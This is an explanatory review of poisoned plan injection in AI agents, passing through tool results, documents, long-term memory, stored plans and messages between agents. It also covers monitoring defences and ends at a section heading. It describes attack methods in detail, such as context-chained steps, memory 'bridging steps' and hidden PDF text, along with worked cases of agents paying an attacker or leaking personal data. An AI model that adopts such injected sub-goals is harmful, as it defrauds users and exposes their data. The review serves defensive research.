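# Poisoned plan injection: detecting when injected sub-goals make an AI agent deviate from its permitted policy

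## What is an agent's plan, and what does it mean to poison it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading the results. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or send a payment. The agent has to break longer tasks into sub-goals, and much of what it reads as it works (emails, web pages, files, notes from earlier sessions) may come from people other than the user. In poisoned plan injection, an attacker writes text where the agent will read it, and the agent takes an objective from that text and pursues it as though the user's task required it. Detecting the attack means noticing that the agent has violated, or is about to violate, its permitted policy, which is the set of rules stating which actions it may take for this task, in what order and with what arguments.

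### The loop and the plan

A language model on its own turns one input into one output. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four further abilities: it takes in information from an environment, keeps state over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment by using tools or messaging other agents.

The software around the model gives it the user's task and a list of available tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. The software executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to write its next call, and the loop continues until it writes a final answer instead.

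*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) expresses this in notation. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the user's prompt, *d*ₜ is external data such as web pages and tool results, *k* is fixed material such as the developer's standing instructions, and *h*ₜ is the stored history. The model assigns probabilities to possible actions given *c*ₜ, the agent takes the most probable one, and that action helps determine *c*ₜ₊₁. The choice of action therefore depends on all four parts, not only on *p*ₜ and *k*, which the user and the developer wrote.

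A plan is the sequence of sub-goals or tool calls that the agent intends to carry out. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, give the example of a user who wants a summary of Alice's latest email and a draft reply. The plan is to find the email, summarise it and write the draft. They distinguish the plan, which describes how the agent can complete the task, from the policy, which describes what the agent may do along the way.

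Some agents write their plans down. Agent-E, one of two open-source web agents that Patlan and colleagues attacked, has a planner that turns the user's request into an ordered list of subtasks and hands them one at a time to a component that operates the browser. After every step, the planner checks progress against the list and revises it if necessary. Browser-use, the other agent, has no such list. Its controller picks a single next step from the user's goal and the record of what has happened so far, so its plan is implicit and an observer can reconstruct it only from the steps. A defender can inspect a written plan, but an attacker can also tamper with it. Patlan and colleagues coined the term "plan injection" for writing malicious steps directly into an agent's stored plan. The wider problem includes every route by which an attacker's text can become a sub-goal, whether or not the agent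 keeps a written plan.

### Why agents change their plans

Replanning means changing the rest of the plan after a new observation, and a useful agent does it all the time. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the provider has replaced the address it planned to call with a newer version. An agent that can replan will look up the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust how it reads the reply, while one that cannot will repeat the failing call. In another of their examples, a programmer asks an agent to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. Each failure log determines the next repair, and each repair changes the next log. A plan written in advance could include branches for a few likely errors, but not for every possible one.

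Some tasks also can't be fully planned until the agent has read something. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a protected agent design of the same name, calls these data-dependent tasks and grades requests by how much they depend on what the agent reads. Requests range from telling Jane that the user will be fifteen minutes late, which doesn't depend on it at all, to doing whatever Jane's email says, which specifies only where to look. Most of the interesting cases, including the paper's own example, lie in between.

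Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded an email from a caterer about last week's team offsite. It contains an invoice and a few outstanding requests. The user asks the agent to take care of these, to pay from the team account, and to let Jane know when it is done. A sensible agent would end up with roughly these sub-goals:

1. Open the email that Jane forwarded.
2. Establish that it contains an invoice, and from which vendor.
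3. Look up that vendor in the company's records.
4. Pay the invoice from the team account.
5. Deal with the caterer's other requests and reply to the caterer.
6. Tell Jane that everything is done.

The user specified the sender, the subject and the account, but the payee, the amount and everything in step 5 come from the email. The agent therefore can't do the job without letting the email shape its plan.

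### Instructions and data in one stream

The email is a problem because it reaches the model in the same form as the user's request. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this to an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will treat whatever the visitor types as data. A language model has no equivalent, since it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) likewise notes that every token, whether from the user, a retrieved document or an attacker, passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates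 pieces of text to one another.

Developers mark where text comes from by wrapping it in system, user or tool tags, and they train models to give the system and the user priority. This helps, but the priority is learned, and other features of the text can outweigh it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect by training simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activations which role tag a passage carried. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put tool tags around genuine user messages. The wording outweighed the tags, and the probes still gave the "user" role a probability of 76 to 88% in the four models tested.

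In a separate test, the researchers hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when they scored it as most user-like. The models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models.

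The order of instructions also affects which one a model follows, and the effect depends on whether they share a message. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as two naming styles for the same field, and changed only how they delivered them. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, the first one's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points. By the researchers' keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies mentioned the conflict. This makes detection harder, because an agent's own account of what it is doing will seldom show that it had to choose between conflicting instructions.

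Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that exploit this missing boundary. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in third-party data that the model retrieves. David C gives an example of the indirect form in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. In the notation of Patlan and colleagues, a direct injection alters *p*ₜ and an indirect one alters *d*ₜ. The caterer's email is an indirect injection, because the user and developer are honest and the attacker controls only some text that the agent has good reason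 to read.

### Two more requests from the caterer

Suppose an attacker adds two lines to the email. In one, the attacker claims that the caterer's bank details have changed and asks for payment to a new account. The other is a request to send the list of attendees, with their dietary and access needs, to an address that appears to be the caterer's. In *Trident*'s account, an unprotected agent makes an irreversible payment to the attacker and emails colleagues' personal data to an outsider.

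Neither line looks like an attack in context. The user has told the agent to act on the caterer's requests, and both lines are phrased as such requests. Suppliers do change banks, and they would mention it in an email with an invoice. Caterers do ask about diets. After some thought, a suspicious reader might wonder why this one needs the list a week after the event, but the email already contains other unsettled matters from it. The agent's plan now has a different payee in step 4 and one more item in step 5, but its overall structure has hardly changed. *Trident* explains that the model that chose the next action had read the attacker's text, and that nothing outside the model can determine how much of the plan came from that text.

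An injected sub-goal is one that the agent adopts because of an attacker's text. A false fact can do harm without creating one. Xiang and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop. The agent looks up the price online, and a planted passage leads it to enter too large an amount. The agent is still pursuing the user's goal of paying Joe, but with the wrong number. Patlan and colleagues likewise list false reasoning separately from goal hijacking among the attacker's aims, and *Trident* excludes from its protection any attack that causes no tool call, such as a misleading summary. The distinction is not always sharp, since the line about the bank details is both a false claim and a request. It counts as an injected sub-goal because it gives the agent a new goal, sending money to a party the user never meant to pay.

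Agents also make mistakes without being attacked. *Trident* reports that the planner picked the wrong record, value or tool in 27 of 48 randomly chosen failed runs of the paper's own system. An agent that pays the wrong vendor by mistake may leave much the same log as one steered by an attacker. If the policy permits payment only to the right vendor, both have deviated, because a deviation is any action outside the permitted policy, whatever its cause. It is harder to decide whether a detector should distinguish attacks from mistakes, and the detectors in use differ on this.

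### How researchers keep score

Three measures used throughout this field come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, calendars, bank accounts and chat channels. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each user task with attacker goals and placed the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it. After each run, a short program checks the state of the simulated workplace, such as whether money has been transferred. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

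Benign utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when an injection is present. Take an invented agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks in peace, which gives it a benign utility of 80%, and then run it 100 times with injections:

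| Attacked runs | User's task completed | User's task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal carried out | 10 | 20 |
| Attacker's goal not carried out | 40 | 30 |

The top row gives an attack success rate of 30%, and the left-hand column gives a utility under attack of 50%. In the ten runs in the top left corner, the agent pays the caterer, informs Jane, and also mails out the attendee list. *Trident* counts these runs as completed tasks. AgentDojo's original definition excludes them because it requires the agent to finish without harmful side effects, so by that definition utility under attack is 40%. Results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

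No single measure is enough, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The results also depend heavily on the tasks. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the content that carries the injection also determines part of the plan. An unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 68.1% of attacked runs on ReplanInject, compared with 34.1% on AgentDojo. It completed 20.2% of the user's ReplanInject tasks under attack, 66 percentage points fewer than without an attack. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the unprotected agent resisted every AgentDojo attack but carried out the attacker's goal in 12.9% of the ReplanInject runs. *Trident* deliberately uses these older models because developers have trained the newest ones to resist the types of injection such benchmarks contain. The results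 are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would be fooled by the caterer's email. They do suggest that a model can learn to reject a command that obviously doesn't belong to the task and remain vulnerable to one that fits it.

Someone protecting the agent in the example has to find out how the attacker's two sub-goals got into the plan. They could have entered through the email itself, a note in the agent's memory, or the stored plan. The defender also has to notice that the payment or the message to the outside address departs from what the user permitted, preferably before the agent executes it. This is difficult because an agent that handles the email correctly also changes its plan after reading it and does things the user never spelled out.

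## How do malicious sub-goals get into a plan?

The caterer's two requests entered the plan through an email that the agent opened in the middle of its task. The attacker's text was in the result that the email tool returned. An attacker could also have planted the requests in a document that the agent reads before planning, in its long-term memory, in the file that holds its plan, or in the input of another agent that reports to it. These routes differ in where the attacker must be able to write and in how long the effect lasts.

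| Route | What the attacker must be able to write | How long the effect usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results during the task | Text that a tool will return, such as an email or a web page | The rest of the task |
| Documents read before the first plan | Background material that the agent starts from | The whole task, because later steps build on the first plan |
| Long-term memory | Text that the agent may save, or queries to an agent with shared memory | Many later tasks |
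| The stored plan | The file or database in which the software keeps the plan | The task that the plan belongs to |
| Reports from other agents | Anything that one of the other agents reads | As long as the agents keep passing it on |

Chu also sorts attacks by duration, according to whether they act within one model call, within one session, across sessions, or only when triggered. Among 116 papers published up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that last beyond a session. Several such benchmarks have appeared since, so the evidence about memory is much better than at the start of the year.

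### Tool results read during the task

To inject a sub-goal through tool output, an attacker only has to write text that one of the agent's tools will return. The text then stays in the model's input for every later step and normally disappears when the task ends.

Early tests used blunt commands. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) appended them to tool results, sometimes after a claim that the task was complete or a request to ignore earlier instructions. Such commands are unrelated to the user's task. A subtler injection gives the agent more of the work it is already doing.

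Howard (2026) gives a harmless example in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five questions and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's text layer, which software can extract but a reader can't see, also contained a sixth problem and some odder additions, including a request that any AI solver identify itself. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved the sixth problem when given the altered quiz, and neither added one when given the ordinary quiz.

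Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra problem was missing from the printed page, and Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions. Neither gave the requested identification, which looked like a command, but both accepted the extra problem, which looked like part of the quiz. Howard ran each model only once per version, so the experiment can't show how often this happens. It does show that text can enlarge a task without appearing to interfere with it, as the request for the attendee list does.

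An attacker can make the change even more gradual. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes an injection that first persuades the agent to run extra searches, supposedly to complete the user's task, and then uses the results to lead it to the attacker's action. The extra searches don't stand out the way an unexpected bank transfer in the middle of a search would.

Tools can carry an attacker's text before the agent calls them. Chu describes malicious servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and hide instructions in the tools' descriptions. The attacker has to get someone to connect the agent to the server, and the text then remains a threat as long as the agent stays connected.

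### Documents read before the first plan

Some agents read background material before they plan, such as a company policy, search results or an applicant's file. An attacker who can write any of this material can influence the plan from the first step. In *PlanFlip*, Wang (2026) tested this on systems of three agents. A Planner turns the user's goal into a list of sub-tasks, an Executor carries them out, and a Critic judges whether the plan and the results still serve the goal. Wang argues that text in the Planner's input does more damage than text in a single tool result, because it can change every sub-task at once. This is true if the agent follows its plan to the end, but if it replans after each observation, a single tool result can also change every remaining sub-task.

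Wang used four kinds of injection, all disguised as tool output or retrieved documents. One replaced the user's objective, one called for an extra step before all others, one supplied false facts to plan from, and one gave the Planner a different role with different rules. The experiments comprised 3,479 episodes across nine models and four scenarios (a financial report, medical information, coding help and travel planning). In each episode, the same model played all three agents, and the Executor worked with simulated tools.

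GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 68%. An attack counts as successful when the Critic labels the plan "drifted" or "unsafe", so an injection that the Planner follows and the Critic misses counts as a failed attack. GPT-5 may have scored highest because it was better at detecting that its own plan had gone wrong, so the measure doesn't support Wang's conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable.

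Wang's measure of attack success can miss large changes to a plan, as the results for GPT-4o show. Hardly any attack on GPT-4o succeeded by Wang's definition, yet its attacked plans differed from its normal plan in 45 to 67% of their steps, depending on the attack. Its unattacked plans differed by 14 to 40%, depending on the scenario. Wang also had another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score how well the plans served the user's goal. Unattacked plans scored the full 1.0, while attacked plans that the Critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama 3.3 70B. Wang attributes these approvals to the Planner and Critic sharing the same weaknesses because they are built on the same model. That is plausible, although a fair judge might also call a plan "aligned" while scoring it 0.8.

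As a defence, Wang had a different model write a reference plan without the attacker's text, and flagged any plan that differed from it by more than 40%. This caught 43 to 89% of the attacks on GPT-4o, depending on the type of attack. It also flagged every attacked run of DeepSeek-R1, whose plans had not changed under attack. Two models can plan the same task differently, so a difference of this size is weak evidence of an injection.

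A bad first plan would matter less if the agent reliably corrected it later. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, measured how often agents make that correction. They built 112 tasks in 16 domains. In one, the agent judged whether a financial product suited a cautious investor. The attacker had written one document that the agent received at the start, which in that example was the product description. All later tool results were genuine, and the tools could supply evidence against the attacker's claims. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and revised their plans after each round of feedback, which in some versions included self-criticism or checks against outside sources.

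Against three existing attacks, the first round of feedback corrected 46% of the plans that had shifted toward the attacker's goal. The second round corrected 13% of the remaining plans, and the third corrected 7% of those still left. About 44% of the plans therefore remained uncorrected after all three rounds.

The researchers tested whether later rounds of correction seem weaker only because earlier rounds have already resolved the easy cases. They blocked correction in one round at a time and let the others proceed normally. Blocking it in the first round raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. They also introduced the same text at different times, keeping the number of remaining feedback rounds constant. The attack succeeded in 43.5% of cases when the text arrived before planning and in 29.9% when it arrived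 after the third round. The researchers call this initialization anchoring, meaning that a direction the agent adopts at the start is hard to change.

The attack works partly because the agent keeps rereading its own earlier reasoning. Replacing the passages that favoured the attacker with neutral ones lowered the attack's success rate from 43.5% to 27.2%. Agents also failed to look up much of the evidence that would have corrected them, and supplying all of it lowered the rate to 18.3%. The attack succeeded more often when the first plan was mildly biased (45.1%) than when it was strongly biased (37.4%). The researchers suggest that a mildly biased plan still looks plausible, while a strongly biased one plainly conflicts with the task.

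They then built an attack that exploits these weaknesses. It succeeded in 76.1% of runs when the attacker could query the target agent a limited number of times beforehand, and in 72.0% when the attacker had no access to it. Without any attack, the agents reached the attacker's preferred conclusion 9.0% of the time. In a preliminary test of a countermeasure, a small model rewrote the history after every round as a record of steps, tool calls and evidence, without the agent's reasoning. This reduced the attack's success rate on one agent from 82% to 35%.

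An attack in these experiments succeeds when the agent reaches a biased conclusion, such as recommending an unsuitable product, which it can do without making a forbidden tool call. That is probably why the attack still succeeded 53% of the time against CaMeL, a design that restricts how untrusted content can affect an agent's plan and tool calls. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would pay the wrong account. Given these rates, though, it is risky to count on replanning to remove a sub-goal that was in the plan from the start.

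### Long-term memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, including the user's preferences, facts from earlier work and methods that have worked before. The software puts these notes back into the model's context when they seem relevant. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to a certain address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference may also leak every later one, long after the email has left its context.

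To succeed, a memory poisoning attack must get through three stages, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls writing, retrieval and utilization. The agent must save something that contains the attacker's goal, a later request must cause the agent to retrieve it, and the agent must then act on it.

The attacker doesn't need access to the memory store, because the agent writes to it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens. An agent may obey text that tells it to remember something. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant, in which case the attacker's text only has to seem relevant. When a session grows too long, the agent may condense it into a summary, and an attacker can make a claim more likely to survive by repeating it. Some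 agents also save a completed task as a reusable procedure, or skill, which includes any step the attacker added. The skill is then in effect a poisoned plan that the agent will follow whenever a similar task comes up.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker's instruction reached memory in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Once there, it affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a note only when it searches its memory. HERMES also creates skills, which OpenClaw doesn't. The attacker's instruction was written into a skill in 58% of attempts,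 and 62% of the poisoned skills affected a later session.

An agent can also lose important context when it saves something to memory. *MemSecBench* (2026) gives the example of a temporary instruction that becomes a lasting rule because the stored version omits the time limit. Every combination of agent software and model in that benchmark was susceptible to memory attacks.

If several people share an agent, the attacker may be one of its users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, called MINJA. The attacker can only send queries and read the replies, but the agent saves past queries from all users, along with its reasoning, in one memory bank. It then uses the most similar ones as examples when it handles new queries.

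In Dong and colleagues' medical example, the attacker wants requests about patient A to return the records of patient B. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false remark that A's data are now stored under B. The agent accepts the remark, repeats it as the first step of its reasoning and saves the exchange. Dong and colleagues call this first step a bridging step because it connects a normal question to the wrong patient. The attacker then repeats the procedure, shortening the remark each time. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions followed by the false reasoning. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples and reasons the same way.

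Dong and colleagues tried this on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced a poisoned record, and 76.8% of later queries about the chosen subject led to the attacker's reasoning. The result depends on users sharing a memory bank. If each user had a separate one, the attacker would first have to take over someone's account. In one of two hospital datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. It stayed above 80% in the other hospital dataset and for the shopping agent.

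MINJA was also hard to detect from the queries alone. A detection prompt written for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 malicious queries in the first hospital dataset but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. A more general prompt caught 123 of the hospital queries and 53 of the shopping queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in the hospital dataset.

MemoryDojo examines how long a single poisoned tool result continues to affect an agent. Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo tasks into sequences of up to 60 sessions, added the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and let the agent continue. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In sequences from a single domain, such as banking, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8 to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When they tailored the text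 to each system, the range rose to 9 to 46%.

An agent that retrieved the original poisoned entry and acted on it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, which created a second poisoned entry. Deleting the first one may therefore not be enough. In longer sequences that mixed domains, the effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. In Letta, which keeps certain core notes in the model's context, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

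The attack succeeded much less often when the memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did so with Letta. Harmless notes competed with the poisoned one for retrieval. Tests that start from an empty memory probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been in use for months. Still, a low rate per task adds up. With a system called Memora, the attack succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of the sequences.

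### The stored plan

The attacker can also change the plan in the place where the software stores it. This is plan injection in the narrow sense. Agent-E, the web agent with a written list of subtasks, starts each session without a history of earlier ones, so an attacker can't exploit old entries. But its planner receives the current plan at every step. Patlan and colleagues therefore extend their description of an agent's context (the user's prompt *p*, external data *d*, fixed material *k* and history *h*) with a term *P* for the plan:

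*c*ₜ = (*p*, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ, *P*)

The attacker inserts some text δ into the plan and leaves everything else as it was:

*c*′ₜ = (*p*, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ, *P* ⊕ δ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ β

The symbol ⊕ stands for insertion, and β limits how much the attacker can insert. The user's request is still intact, so the planner may be able to detect that the new steps don't follow from it.

The attack assumes that someone can write to the stored plan. Patlan and colleagues consider this realistic because agents often keep their context on the user's device or with an outside service, where a malicious browser extension or poor security could expose it. They cite a DeepSeek database containing chat contexts and access keys, which researchers found open to the public in January 2025. They describe their attacker as weak, unable to alter the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt. But anyone who can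 edit an agent's stored plan already has more access to the system than the person impersonating the caterer, who can only send an email.

The researchers distinguish three levels of injection. Suppose the user has asked for a recipe. A non-contextual injection adds an unrelated step, such as sending the user's address to an outside website. A task-aligned injection stays on the subject, for example by recommending a particular grocery app for the ingredients. A context-chained injection connects the user's goal to the attacker's through steps that each seem to give a reason for the next. For example, it might have the agent find nearby restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and send that information to the attacker's site.

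In their first experiment, Patlan and colleagues tried to make Agent-E state a false fact, express a chosen opinion, advertise a product or send out private data. They wrote 15 test cases for each aim and ran each case five times. Task-aligned injections succeeded in 94.7% of runs on opinion questions, 78.7% on advertising and 18.7% on factual questions. The agent could check a factual claim online, such as which country has the largest population, but it could not refute an opinion that way.

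For private data, the success rate depended on how well the injected steps fitted the task. Non-contextual injections never succeeded, task-aligned ones succeeded 35.6% of the time, and context-chained ones 53.3%. Context-chained injections were therefore about one and a half times as successful as task-aligned ones. The difference is 17.7 percentage points, though Patlan and colleagues call it a 17.7% increase in their abstract.

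The second experiment used 45 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, and the attacker always wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, attacks through web pages and through the stored context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added safety warnings to the system prompt and wrapped web content in tags that marked it as data. These defences made attacks through web pages much less successful, but a context-chained injection into the plan still succeeded 46% of the time on Agent-E. Browser-use has no written plan, so the researchers altered its stored history instead and succeeded 63% of the time. Task-aligned injections succeeded 21% of the time on Agent-E and 31% on Browser-use.

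It's not surprising that the defences failed here, since they told the model to distrust web content, but the attacker's steps arrived in a part of the context that the planner treats as its own work. Patlan and colleagues tested only defences that change the prompt. They recommend that developers protect the integrity of stored context. Software that could verify that nobody had edited the plan would stop this attack, however well the new steps fitted in.

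Both agents ran on GPT-4o, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini operating Agent-E's browser. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The advantage of injections that fit the task is more likely to have lasted, as the ReplanInject results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that requires similarly privileged access. It hides an instruction in the system prompt, and the instruction takes effect only under certain conditions. This could happen if, for instance, the operator obtained the prompt from a dishonest supplier. The instruction can affect every task until the operator replaces the prompt.

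### Reports from other agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so an attacker can reach the planner indirectly. A research agent may read a poisoned web page and repeat part of it in its report. Even a message explaining why a step failed can carry the attacker's text back to the planner. Chu warns that a single compromised agent can spread an attacker's goal through a whole system because the agents trust one another. Wang mentions earlier work on malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent, and on attackers who alter the messages between agents.

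An attacker can also imitate another agent without compromising one. In Wang's experiments, the injection that changed the Planner's role was disguised as an update from the coordinating agent. With GPT-5, the Critic flagged the plan as off course in 75% of these episodes.

We have less evidence about this route than about the others, particularly over long periods. Of the 144 classifications in Chu's survey, only nine concerned attacks that outlast a session or wait for a trigger and that target coordination between agents, the surrounding supply chain or governance. The effect could last a long time because any agent that saves the attacker's text to memory can reintroduce it in a later session.

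Passing a sub-goal between agents can also hide where it came from. Once a planner has accepted the request for the attendee list, it may send the email agent only an instruction to attach the list and send it to a given address. The email agent never receives the caterer's message. Unless the software records the source, a detector that examines only the email agent's input will find an ordinary instruction from the planner.

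## What counts as a deviation from the permitted policy?

An instruction to email an attendee list to an outside address may be part of an agent's job or a breach of its policy. Telling which requires knowing how the policy defines a deviation, as well as what the instruction says. Under one definition, a call is a deviation if the agent lacked permission to make it. Under another, it is a deviation if an outsider learned anything about the user's private data. A recent refinement counts only what an agent immune to injected instructions would have kept private. These definitions classify the calls in the caterer example differently, so a detector's results are hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses.

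### Permitted calls and permitted sequences

The simplest policy is a list of the tool calls an agent may make, often with limits on their arguments. A reference monitor, a trusted component that every call must pass through, compares each call with the list and blocks anything that isn't on it.

Checking calls one at a time misses violations that arise only from several calls together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend at most $100 on one purchase and $250 overall. In one day it makes three purchases of $90, which are each allowed but total $270. To block the third purchase, the monitor has to add it to the $180 already spent. Violations can also arise from combining different kinds of quantities. A loan application may pass separate checks on income, amount and debt even though its combined risk score, which nobody calculated, would have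 required a referral.

Running totals can also fail when several agents share a budget. If two agents check the total at the same moment, each may find enough money left for its own purchase, and together they overspend. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) have the monitor check the total and reserve the money in one indivisible step. They prove that spending then stays within the budget *B*, however many agents share it and however often they retry. The proof covers only a single budget, so an attacker who splits a goal across *n* tasks, each with a fresh budget, can still spend up to *nB*. Four tasks with the $250 limit would allow $1,000. Preventing this requires a further limit across all the user's tasks.

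Security automata can express rules that depend on earlier actions. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run, and introduces security automata to describe them. Each action moves the automaton from one state to another. If the current state has no rule for the next action, the monitor stops the program. An automaton for the caterer task might start in a state that allows outside email and move to one that doesn't once the agent opens the attendee list.

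Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the two conditions a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it. The sequence of actions in a run must be enough to decide whether that run complies, and a compliant run must not contain a violation at any earlier point. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule against emailing outsiders after opening the list, because one particular call breaks it. It can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually tell Jane, because the agent might still do so until the run ends. So a monitor that is good at catching added sub-goals could miss an injection that makes an agent drop one of its own.

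Recent policy systems for agents use rules of this kind. For example, one rule in *Tether* (2026) forbids the agent to upload a copy of a protected file unless it has rewritten the copy. The rule is precise when the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files. When the agent has only a general command line, the monitor has only the text of the commands to check, so the rule can only approximate what its author meant.

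*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules that make finer distinctions depend on content in the history that an attacker may be able to write. For example, a rule might allow payments to any account number that appeared in an earlier tool result. The attacker's account would qualify because it appeared in the caterer's email, which is a tool result.

Other rules depend on what the agent and customer said. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studied agents on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies. About two thirds of the airline requirements are procedural, such as offering insurance or getting the customer's explicit confirmation before booking a flight. A monitor that sees only the arguments of the booking call can't check either. The study used a second language model as a checker. When the conversation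 was removed from the checker's input, the agent failed in all 104 runs that required it to make a change, such as a booking. With the conversation included, it succeeded in 26%.

### What a signed grant guarantees

To prevent an attacker's text from extending the policy, Wei and Xiong use a signed grant, which a trusted service issues before the agent starts work. The grant contains a set *C* of permitted effects, such as disclosing a report to Alice or spending up to $50. They use effects rather than tools because permission to use an email tool doesn't specify what the agent may send or to whom.

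Each tool comes with a signed contract stating the effects that a call could have. If κ(*c*) is the set of possible effects of call *c*, the monitor allows the call only if

κ(*c*) ⊆ *C*

Wei and Xiong prove that every effect the monitor permits then belongs to *C*, whatever the agent reads. The attacker's text can change which call the agent proposes, but the monitor checks the new call against the same set. A new grant forged in that text won't have a valid signature.

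The result follows almost directly from how the monitor works, so its practical value depends on the assumptions that every effect passes through a monitor and that the contracts include everything the tools can do. Wei and Xiong consider the second assumption harder to meet, because nobody can fully inspect an outside company's service. They haven't yet measured how the design performs in use.

The theorem does not cover which permitted effects the agent will choose. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that may send a report to Alice, and a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob. If the grant lists only Alice, the monitor blocks the message to Bob. If the user approved both recipients, the document can lead the agent to choose Bob, and the monitor will allow the message. A grant that fixes every argument prevents this, but the attacker's text can still affect which permitted calls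 the agent makes, in what order, and whether it finishes the task.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) describe an attack that stays within the agent's permissions in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They ran 13 tasks containing injections on two small open-weight models. With their strictest monitor in place, the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in 7.7%. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attacker wanted the report to be false. Checking the arguments more closely wouldn't solve this, because the agent is allowed to write the report and only the report's content is wrong.

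The user in the caterer example can't set every argument in advance, because the amount and the outstanding requests are in the email. Wei and Xiong's grants can let a trusted source supply a missing argument, so the account number could come from the company's vendor records. But no trusted record lists what the caterer is still waiting for. *Trident* tries to narrow this gap with layered policies.

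### Noninterference

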